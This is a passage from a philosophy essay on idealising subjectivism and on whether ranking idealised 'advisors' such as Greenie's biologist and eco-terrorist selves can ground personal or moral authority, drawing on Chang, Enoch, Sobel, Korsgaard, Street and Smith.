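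Chang explains this by dividing deliberation into two stages. At the first, we consider our *given reasons*, which come from facts about value or from our desires. If these don't settle the choice, we can move to the second stage and create a *voluntarist reason* by committing ourselves, that is, by willing some consideration to be a reason for us. The would-be acrobat might commit herself to the thrill of performing, or even to her cousin's whim that she should join the circus. Together with her given reasons, this new reason may make the circus the career she has most reason to choose.

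The thrill was already one of her given reasons, so she may seem to count it twice. Chang replies that one consideration can provide two reasons if they have different sources, just as an apple can exert both a gravitational and an electromagnetic force on the same object.

Flipping a coin would select a career for Greenie without giving her any more reason to choose it. Chang accepts that merely picking something can affect our later reasons, since it may be foolish to swap what we picked for something slightly worse than the option we turned down. But those later reasons would rest on what she calls "the rational equivalent of a coin flip". By committing herself, a person helps to determine what she has most reason to do, and so who she would be if she were perfectly rational. On this account, Greenie partly makes the biologist her ideal self by committing herself to the study of the sea,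 rather than discovering an ideal self that was already settled.

Critics of the idea that we can create reasons by willing them often bring up a Mafioso who wills himself a reason to murder his rival. Chang argues that this objection defeats simpler versions of the idea but not hers. On her view, we can create reasons only after our given reasons have run out, and the Mafioso presumably has given reasons that rule out murder. But if all Greenie's given reasons come from what her ideal selves want, and one of those selves is the eco-terrorist, her given reasons may run out with bombing still among the options. A commitment could then tip the balance in favour of bombing.

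It is also puzzling how an act of will could create a reason at all. Chang agrees in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that such powers seem mysterious, and argues that we cannot adequately explain them by appealing to social practices, normative principles, human interests or values. Promising may not create a reason in this way, because there may simply be a principle that we should do what we promise. A person who promises to come to lunch would then trigger a reason that the principle already provided for. Chang means a stronger power, in which the will itself is the source of the reason.

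*Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint* (2019) objects that Chang's account cannot, on its own, reconcile the weight of commitments with the claim that they are acts of will. If the acrobat created her reason just by willing it, she can apparently get rid of it in the same way when her training becomes painful, and a commitment that disappears when it becomes inconvenient is hardly a commitment. The paper proposes instead that in committing herself a person holds herself accountable, and so comes under an obligation to herself that other considerations can outweigh. This explains why giving up too easily would be a failure. But people can normally release others from obligations owed to them, so we would need to know why the acrobat can't release herself.

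Buss's (2022) account of commitment, in *Personal ideals and the ideal of rational agency*, raises a different problem for both Chang and the active view. According to Buss, to take on an ideal is to assume that it really is a good way to be. A woman who is committed to being a good enough daughter sees her mother's illness as giving her a reason to help and as requiring her to do so. She does not usually cite her own commitment as the reason. Similarly, Greenie would probably commit herself to the biologist's life because the sea and its animals seemed to her to matter. If she became convinced that they mattered only because she had chosen them, she might find it harder to stay committed.

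This does not prove that anything matters independently of our choices. Buss allows that someone could have the ideal of being a good enough Mafiosa and be profoundly mistaken about her reasons. But those who think we create some of our reasons need to explain why creating them feels so much like recognising them.

### Improving in small steps

Greenie might avoid choosing a finished ideal self by improving herself a little at a time and letting each version approve the next. She could begin by getting enough sleep and paying off her debts. Once rested, she could decide what to read, and once well read, she could decide whom to argue with. No version has to trust an alien advisor, because each defers only to someone slightly better placed than herself. A self-endorsing idealisation may be as strange as the Greenie who counts lighthouses. This process differs from looking for one because it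 has to start from the actual Greenie, and each version must approve the next change in advance.

The suggestion is sensible as practical advice, and it doesn't require a complete account of what makes things valuable. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, sets a similarly modest standard for a goal that an AI system might pursue. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for specifying such a goal through a procedure for working it out instead of stating it outright. Christiano does not think his specification adequately solves the problem of controlling AI, but he claims that a system pursuing it without caveats would at least not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

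Small steps are most helpful at the beginning, when some changes are obvious improvements. After Greenie has slept and paid her debts, she has to decide whether to spend the next year in solitude or in the animal hospital, and she may approve of either. The two paths could turn her into quite different people, even if she approved of every step along the way.

Even the obvious steps may favour some of her values over others. Greenie's anger about pollution may be strongest when she is exhausted, and her love of quiet study strongest when she is rested. A month's holiday would then strengthen the biologist's case relative to the eco-terrorist's before anyone had considered the arguments. It would not be a neutral first step, even if we welcomed its effect.

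Greenie might also be horrified by the hundredth version of herself even if she approves of the first and each version approves of the next. If the versions have only evidential authority, small risks of error can add up. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of introducing an error that no later version notices, the chance of at least one such error in a hundred steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the versions have constitutive authority, we still need a reason to side with the hundredth against the Greenie who began the process. Greenie could insist on approving every version herself, but she would then have to judge the later ones without the knowledge and experience they were created to have.

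## Whether a further ideal supplies moral authority or only moves the question

When the hundredth Greenie tells the first to sell her house, the first can ask why that should settle anything. She could ask the same about the calm meta-advisor who ranks the banker above the biologist. The *relocation objection* is the charge that a meta-advisor needs the same justification as the advisors she ranks, so the problem of authority has only moved. As an argument, it runs:

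1. A descriptive fact about what an advisor would say does not by itself settle what Greenie should do.
2. It is a descriptive fact about what an advisor would say that the calm meta-advisor would rank the banker first.
3. So this fact does not by itself settle whether Greenie should follow the banker.

This argument already applies at the second level of advisors, so unlike the regress, it doesn't depend on appealing to a third.

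Premise 2 holds for any theory that specifies the meta-advisor in purely descriptive terms. An opinion about whom Greenie *ought* to follow sounds evaluative, but it is just a fact about the meta-advisor that he or she holds it. In the same way, if an editor thinks that interest rates ought to fall, it is just a fact about her that she thinks so. Describing the meta-advisor as wise would guarantee that the ranking is right, but it would also make the account circular.

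Premise 1 also seems true, but it is less of a problem for idealising subjectivists than it appears. The chair of a meeting, unlike a passer-by, can close it by declaring it closed, but only because the rules give the chair that power. An idealising subjectivist can say that a principle plays the same role as those rules, namely that what is good for Greenie is what her ideal advisor would want for her. This principle and the facts about the advisor together determine what is good for Greenie, and the principle is not something an advisor says.

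The objector will ask what supports the principle, but she can fairly demand only so much. In an 1895 story by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds, as a premise, the rule that permits the step. The tortoise then demands a rule for the new step, and so on without end. Nobody could reach any conclusion if every such rule had to be added as a premise. Believers in independent values would do no better than subjectivists, because even if it were a plain fact that bombing is wrong, the tortoise could ask why Greenie should heed it.

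A fairer question is what favours one principle over a rival of the same kind. "Follow the advisor your calm self would pick" and "follow the advisor your compassionate self would pick" seem equally plausible. A theorist who chooses between them should give a reason, even if no theorist can give reasons for ever.

### Enoch's challenge

A similar question arises about the first level of idealisation. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks why anyone who thinks that value depends on attitudes should look to idealised attitudes. The natural answer is that an improved advisor is a better guide to an independent truth, just as a watch is a better guide to the time with a fresh battery. But if the watch's reading determined the time, a fresh battery could not make it more accurate. Those who deny that there is an independent truth about value therefore need another reason to idealise.

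Enoch considers three reasons for appealing to idealised attitudes. One is that they give more believable verdicts than actual attitudes do. He grants this for the sake of argument, but points out that we could build any number of theories to fit the verdicts we want, so a good theory needs something else in its favour. Another comes from David Lewis, who noted that people who are unsure whether they want something try to imagine it fully. Enoch thinks the best explanation is that people believe, perhaps falsely, that imagining things clearly helps them find out what is really valuable. The habit would then support the evidential reading of ideal advisors, not the constitutive one.

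The last rationale is openly revisionary. Perhaps ordinary thought about value is confused, and idealised attitudes are the best replacement for the independent values people wrongly believed in. Enoch concedes that his arguments do not apply to this proposal, and concludes that only a revisionary theory is likely to justify idealising. This is a large concession because, as Sobel points out, Brandt, Lewis, Williams and Railton all offered their accounts in roughly this revisionary spirit.

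Enoch also argues that subjectivists have a standing reason to prefer actual attitudes. Railton wanted a person's good to engage her, and Williams wanted her reasons to be able to explain what she does. Enoch takes both concerns to be about people as they are. He thinks theorists start from actual desires, meet counterexamples like the petrol case, and idealise to avoid them.

### Sobel's reply

Sobel thinks Enoch has missed the obvious rationale. Testers who want to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best might clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case her toothpaste spoils the first one. They can do all this, and even make the test double-blind, without believing that some flavour is the correct one to like. The precautions track only the non-evaluative fact of what each flavour tastes like to her.

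On Sobel's account, idealising does the same for larger choices. Sidgwick had asked for desires formed with a "perfect forecast", emotional as well as intellectual, of what it would be like to get the thing desired. A subjectivist should care about the forecast because she thinks that wanting a thing makes it good for a person, so she needs to know whether the person really wants *that* thing. The woman who is desperate to marry her high school sweetheart imagines a marriage quite unlike the one she would get. Sobel agrees that she does want to marry him in the ordinary sense. But her desire would not survive an accurate picture of the marriage, so in another sense she does not want the marriage she would actually get. Informed desires are more genuinely for their objects, and Sobel thinks this is enough to justify giving them special authority.

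He also denies that actual desires start with a stronger claim to authority than idealised ones. Travellers ask local people where to eat, and it would be strange to refuse their advice on the ground that the resulting desires would be alien. Besides, if every actual desire counted, so would the ones a person disowns, so counting them all seems a poor way to keep her good from alienating her. Enoch was not persuaded, as the title of his rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, indicates.

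Sobel's reply seems right about information on the options. It also gives a meta-advisor a basis for ranking advisors, since she could demote the banker for having a rosy idea of life in Brussels. But it supports calmness or prayer only if they help people see what their options are like. Judith would say that prayer helps, while her sceptical friend would say that it distorts the picture. And a perfect forecast, like full information in general, gives no grounds for choosing between two advisors who both have it, such as the biologist and the eco-terrorist.

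Sobel mentions a second rationale, that desires formed with knowledge of all the facts are as influenced by reason as desires can be. He sets it aside because Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and Lewis only that she imagine things accurately. This rationale also would not distinguish the biologist from the eco-terrorist.

### Dorsey's reply

In the abstract of a talk, Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealising have overlooked how different the roles of idealisation in a subjectivist theory can be. Kelley (2021), in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments against Judgment Subjectivism*, describes two of these roles. A subjectivist can say that what is good for Greenie is what Greenie *would* value if she were idealised, or can say that it is what Greenie *does* value and use idealisation to explain what valuing something consists in.

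Dorsey takes the second course. On his view, a person values something if she would believe it was good for her, provided her beliefs about her good were coherent and she had fully considered what the thing is like. Someone may think being a philosopher is good for him because he expects fame and money. If he would stop believing this once he learned what philosophers' lives are like, he does not value being a philosopher now.

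This answers Enoch neatly, because Dorsey counts only actual values and so does not have to explain why hypothetical ones should overrule them. It helps Greenie less. Her beliefs about her good conflict, and one way of making them coherent may favour marine biology while another favours bombs. If so, Dorsey's account does not determine which life she values, and we still need a way to choose between the two, which is what the meta-advisor was meant to provide.

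Kelley's own objection concerns people who believe that nothing is good or bad for anyone. Felicity came to believe this in a graduate seminar, and went on to have a happy marriage, loving children, a successful career and skill at the piano. Mallory came to believe it in a similar seminar, and now lives in a secret prison where her captors torture her every day. Both women's beliefs are coherent, and we can suppose that no amount of thought would change them. If things are good or bad for a person only when she would believe so, nothing benefits Felicity and nothing harms Mallory. Their lives since the seminars would then be equally good for them, which is very hard to accept.

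Kelley argues that no plausible account of the idealised conditions would avoid this. Advisors create a similar risk, because Greenie's best-informed self might be persuaded by the same arguments and decline to rank anyone. It would be odd if the biologist's life stopped being good for Greenie because Greenie's idealised self had accepted these metaphysical arguments.

### The open question argument

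Suppose a theorist goes further and claims that "good for Greenie" *means* "favoured by the advisor whom her calm meta-advisor ranks first". G. E. Moore devised a test for such claims in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Nobody who understands the word "bachelor" wonders whether bachelors are unmarried. But Greenie can understand the words, accept that the top-ranked banker wants her to keep the house, and still wonder whether keeping it would be good for her. Because that question is open, Moore would conclude that the two expressions do not refer to the same property.

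Naturalists, who hold that facts about value are natural facts, reply that the test shows only a difference in meaning. The morning star and the evening star are both the planet Venus, although people who understood both names could doubt this before astronomers discovered it. Similarly, what is good for Greenie might be the same thing as what a certain advisor favours, even if nobody could discover this by thinking about what the words mean.

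The reply shows that Moore's argument is not a proof, but it does not explain why the question about Greenie's good persists. Astronomers who had traced the planet's path had nothing left to ask, whereas Greenie could learn everything about her calm meta-advisor and still feel that she had something to decide. In *Agency and the Open Question Argument* (2003), Rosati argues that the question stays open because we are agents. An agent can step back from any fact about herself, including what she wants, what she would want, and how a meta-advisor's ranking comes out, and ask whether to be guided by it.

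A naturalist can answer that Greenie's good is settled and only whether she should pursue it remains open. Hume's knave similarly grants that he is unjust and asks why that should matter to him. This reply works for a person's good, since someone may have reason to sacrifice it, but it works badly for what she has most reason to do. If Greenie agreed that she had most reason to keep the house and then asked whether to keep it, it is hard to see what she would be asking.

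*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, makes the related point that many realists have wanted more than the existence of facts about value. It quotes Allan Gibbard, who wrote that in deciding what to do we think as if some properties had a "conclusive to-be-doneness" built in. The paper also cites Sharon Street's objection to naturalists such as Richard Boyd that another community could use its word "good" for a different natural property, and no standard independent of both communities' attitudes would make one use better than the other.

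Suppose a town of accountants calls an act good when the advisor preferred by the calm meta-advisor wants it, and a town of vets calls an act good when the advisor preferred by the compassionate meta-advisor wants it. The accountants say that selling the house is not good, the vets say that it is, and both speak truly in their own language. Greenie speaks both languages, so even if goodness really is identical to some advisor's verdict, she may still not know whether to sell.

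### What could make a ranking correct

Realists about value have the simplest account of a correct ranking. For them, an advisor belongs at the top if she is the best judge of facts that do not depend on her. Asarnow's *Rational Internalism* distinguishes two views of reasons open to realists. Objectivists analyse reasons in terms of other normative or evaluative facts, while primitivists think facts about reasons have no analysis. On either view, the meta-advisor just reports which advisors are reliable and supplies no authority.

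But the realist has to explain how we could know such facts and how they could motivate us. Asarnow defends the requirement that something is a reason for a person to act only if she can act for that reason. He thinks this requirement is compatible with objective values, but that the usual forms of objectivism have trouble explaining why it is true.

An idealising subjectivist must say that a ranking is correct for Greenie if some suitably idealised version of her would produce it. All the difficulties we have met concern what makes an idealisation suitable.

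Constructivists offer a position in between. On Street's version, an evaluative claim is true for a person if it follows from her own values together with the non-evaluative facts. What follows from her values may differ from what she would think after some process of improvement. This is an advantage in the case of the novel that turns generous readers into egoists, because the constructivist asks whether egoism follows from what the reader valued before she opened the book and can ignore how pleased she is afterwards. But Greenie's values conflict, and some must yield to others before anyone can work out what follows from them. We can test each value from the standpoint of the rest, as Street suggests, but more than one set of values may pass.

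### Korsgaard and the Mafioso

Constructivists disagree about how much follows from valuing anything at all, and Christine Korsgaard thinks morality does. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she starts from the fact that people, unlike other animals, can notice an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. They need an answer before they can go on, and Korsgaard thinks the impulse gives them a reason if they endorse it on reflection. What they endorse depends on their *practical identity*, the description under which they value themselves, such as mother, Catholic or scientist. They have an obligation when doing otherwise would mean losing that identity.

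Practical identities might seem only to move the question, since Judith could ask why she should remain a Catholic. Korsgaard answers that people need *some* practical identity to have reasons at all, and that they need one because they are human beings who reflect. So anyone who treats her own ends as worth pursuing already values her humanity, meaning her capacity to choose ends. Korsgaard then argues that reasons are by nature public, so nobody can consistently value humanity in herself and ignore it in others. If this argument works, no identity that requires killing people could survive full reflection, and Greenie could rule out the eco-terrorist without consulting a meta-advisor.

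G. A. Cohen replied in the same volume with the example of a Mafioso, which has remained a problem for such theories. The Mafioso lives by a code of strength and honour, and does not believe in treating others as he would like them to treat him. When the code requires something hideous he may feel like shirking, but he would despise himself if he did. He seems to have everything that gives Judith her obligations, so Korsgaard's account appears to imply that he is obliged to commit murder.

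Korsgaard concedes that the Mafioso's obligation is in a sense real. But she thinks he also has a deeper obligation to give up the role, which he would discover if he kept reflecting. Her argument then depends on the step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone's, which is hard to defend. The Mafioso may value his capacity to choose because it is his. He can understand his victim's reasons without sharing them, much as a goalkeeper understands why the striker wants to score without wanting the same thing.

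Julia Markovits has tried to reach a similar Kantian conclusion from the idea of coherence. As Sobel describes her argument, she criticises someone who explains each of his reasons separately, saying, for example, that he has reason to play Parcheesi because he values playing it. She finds it "arbitrary and dogmatic" to value unrelated ends without some deeper account of why they matter. That may be a fair criticism of some people, but having unrelated ends is not contradictory. If coherence requires more than consistency, it becomes an ideal that needs defending, as simplicity did. Even then, it may not support the Kantian conclusion, since the Mafioso's life may be more unified than most.

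In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), Enoch objects that this strategy only moves the question, because we can still ask why anyone should care about being an agent if being one brings such commitments. Someone could be a "shmagent", who behaves much like an agent but lacks whatever aim agents must have. Defenders reply that asking for a reason is already acting as an agent, so nobody can ask from outside agency. This is quite a good reply, and there is no similar one for a meta-advisor, since Greenie can ask for reasons without being calm. But it helps her only if being an agent commits her to enough to choose between her advisors, and the biologist and the eco-terrorist are both agents.

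### Street's eccentrics

Street thinks that agency commits us to very little. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses people she calls *ideally coherent eccentrics*. One is Gibbard's version of the emperor Caligula, who wants above all to make others suffer and whose attitudes are entirely consistent. Derek Parfit imagined another, a man who cares about his future pain except when it will come on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought it obvious that the man has a reason to avoid the agony.

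Street replies that when we imagine the eccentric, we tend to picture a confused human being who must, underneath, care as we do. As described, though, he has no buried sympathy for us to appeal to and no moments of doubt. He is more like a visitor from another planet than a cruel or foolish neighbour. Street thinks that once we imagine him properly, it is no longer obvious that he is making a mistake, and we should accept that what matters depends on the values someone starts with. But some people find that the more vividly they imagine the agony, the surer they are that he has a reason to avoid it.

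Caligula is a particularly hard case for anyone who hopes a hierarchy of advisors will supply moral authority. His calm self, his informed self and the meta-advisor who ranks them could all favour torture, and each could approve of the others. He has fewer conflicts to settle than Greenie. Street can still say that we have every reason to stop him, since our reasons come from our values and not his, but she can't say that he has overlooked a reason of his own. Asarnow notes that many people think morality gives reasons even to those it does not move. Anyone more confident of that than of the link between reasons and motivation will think that Caligula refutes Street's view.

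### Whether rational advisors would agree

Michael Smith hopes that no fully rational Caligula is possible. Moral judgements look like beliefs, which can be true or false, yet they seem to move people to act, as we would expect desires to do. Smith (1989) discusses this puzzle, and in *The Moral Problem* (1994) he applied his advice model to it. On this model, to judge that one has a reason is to believe something about what one's fully rational self would want. Such a belief can be false, and a rational person who holds it will be moved to act accordingly.

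Smith adds that reasons are not relative to the person. If Greenie has a reason to leave the power station alone, *all* fully rational people would want her to leave it alone in her circumstances. Her tastes can count among those circumstances, so his view does not require everyone to want the same career. But if the biologist and the eco-terrorist still disagreed about the same act in the same circumstances, at least one of them would not yet be fully rational. Fully rational advisors would not need to be ranked, because they would agree. Unlike advisors who average their opinions, they would do so without deferring to one another.

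Smith's evidence is that people who argue carefully have come to agree about moral matters that once divided them, such as slavery. He thinks that many remaining disagreements persist because people have not reflected enough or have deferred to an authority. The successful criminal thinks he has reason to enrich himself however much he harms others. Smith accuses him of intellectual arrogance because he sticks to this opinion although nearly everyone rejects it.

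The accusation of arrogance assumes that the criminal and his critics disagree about a single question. If he thinks that reasons differ from person to person, he is no more arrogant than someone who likes anchovies in a family that hates them. The historical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because human beings have similar bodies and have long lived alongside each other. Smith's claim covers every possible fully rational creature, so even one coherent Caligula would refute it.

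Enoch's point about the watch applies here too. Mathematicians who have never met prove the same theorems, and the obvious explanation is that the theorems are true whatever anyone wants. A realist could explain agreement about value in the same way. Someone who denies that there are independent values needs another explanation, and in later work Smith looked for one in the nature of agency. An agent who reasons over time depends on her later self not to wreck what she is doing. So an ideal agent wants not to interfere with her own reasoning, and Smith argues that it would be arbitrary for her not to extend this concern to other people. The argument rightly starts from something every agent relies on. But Caligula does not rely on his victims' reasoning in the way he relies on his own, so he has a reason to treat the cases differently.

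If rational advisors would not agree, Smith's analysis implies that nobody has any reasons, not even a reason to avoid drinking petrol. Most people would rather give up the analysis. They could instead let reasons vary from person to person. This would preserve the reason to avoid drinking petrol, but someone could still have most reason to blow up a power station.

Nobody has proved that a coherent Caligula would meet every requirement of rationality, so Smith's hope may still be right. We could easily guarantee that all fully rational advisors oppose torture by defining full rationality to include giving weight to other people's suffering, but that would build the moral conclusion into the definition.

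### Personal and moral authority

Suppose there is a convincing argument for ranking the eco-terrorist first among Greenie's advisors. The night watchman at the power station could agree that Greenie's values support this life and still see no reason to let her in. His own best advisor wants him to call the police. The two rankings don't contradict each other, because one is about what Greenie should do by her standards and the other is about what he should do by his. But the watchman also thinks it would be *wrong* for Greenie to kill him, and he doesn't mean that it would be a poor expression of her values.

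Less violent cases show the same gap. Suppose Judith's atheist sister has a new baby, and the prayerful advisor, whom Judith has excellent grounds for ranking first, wants the baby baptised. That gives the sister no reason to arrange a christening, and it doesn't entitle Judith to baptise the baby secretly while babysitting. A ranking can have *personal authority* over the person whose advisors it ranks without having *moral authority*, which would make her answerable to others for what she does to them.

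A harmless ranking is not enough. If the biologist comes first, the watchman is safe, but only because of how Greenie's psychology happens to be arranged. The watchman's objection to being killed does not depend on what Greenie would want after a year of solitary thought.

A theorist could add an impartial advisor to protect the watchman. Railton's account of moral rightness does roughly this, by asking what would be rational from a standpoint that takes equal account of everyone's interests. The watchman's life now counts for as much as Greenie's. But Greenie can ask why this standpoint should matter to her, and Railton, who allowed that the knave may have no reason to be just, cannot promise her an answer she will care about. She may not care that the impartial advisor forbids killing, and her own advisors, whose advice does matter to her, may tell her to kill. Korsgaard and Smith both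 try to derive moral authority and authority the agent cares about from one source, so much depends on whether their arguments succeed. Judith may believe that God already has both, but then she faces the Euthyphro dilemma.

### When moving the question does no harm

Moving a question to another level is often the best way to answer it. Ruth's colleagues learn something when they check her watch against a phone. Similarly, if Greenie's advisors have only evidential authority, she learns something by asking who has the better record. Even with constitutive advisors, a question left unresolved at one level may have an answer at the next. If the meta-advisor discovers that the banker has never grasped what an office in Brussels is like, Sobel's rationale gives Greenie a new reason to discount the banker.

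Explanation stops somewhere for realists too, so this is also not a problem. Those who let Greenie's actual choice settle the matter can allow that her choice rests on no further ranking, because they have accepted that no standard lies behind it.

Meta-advisors do not help Greenie choose if they share the features that made the first advisors hard to choose between. She could not decide between the biologist and the banker because both were well informed, consistent and recognisably her. If the same is true of the calm and the compassionate meta-advisor, they give her no new ground for choosing. This defeats a theory that combines three claims: that only idealised attitudes make things good for Greenie, that one of her equally informed advisors is nevertheless the right one, and that neither independent values nor Greenie's actual choice picks that advisor out. A theorist can rescue the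 theory by giving up any one of these claims, by admitting independent values, accepting that neither advisor's life is better for Greenie, or letting Greenie choose.

None of these repairs is certain to protect the watchman. Independent values would protect him if they included a prohibition on killing him. If the theorist accepts a tie between the biologist and the eco-terrorist, bombing remains one of Greenie's options. If she lets Greenie choose, Greenie may choose bombing.
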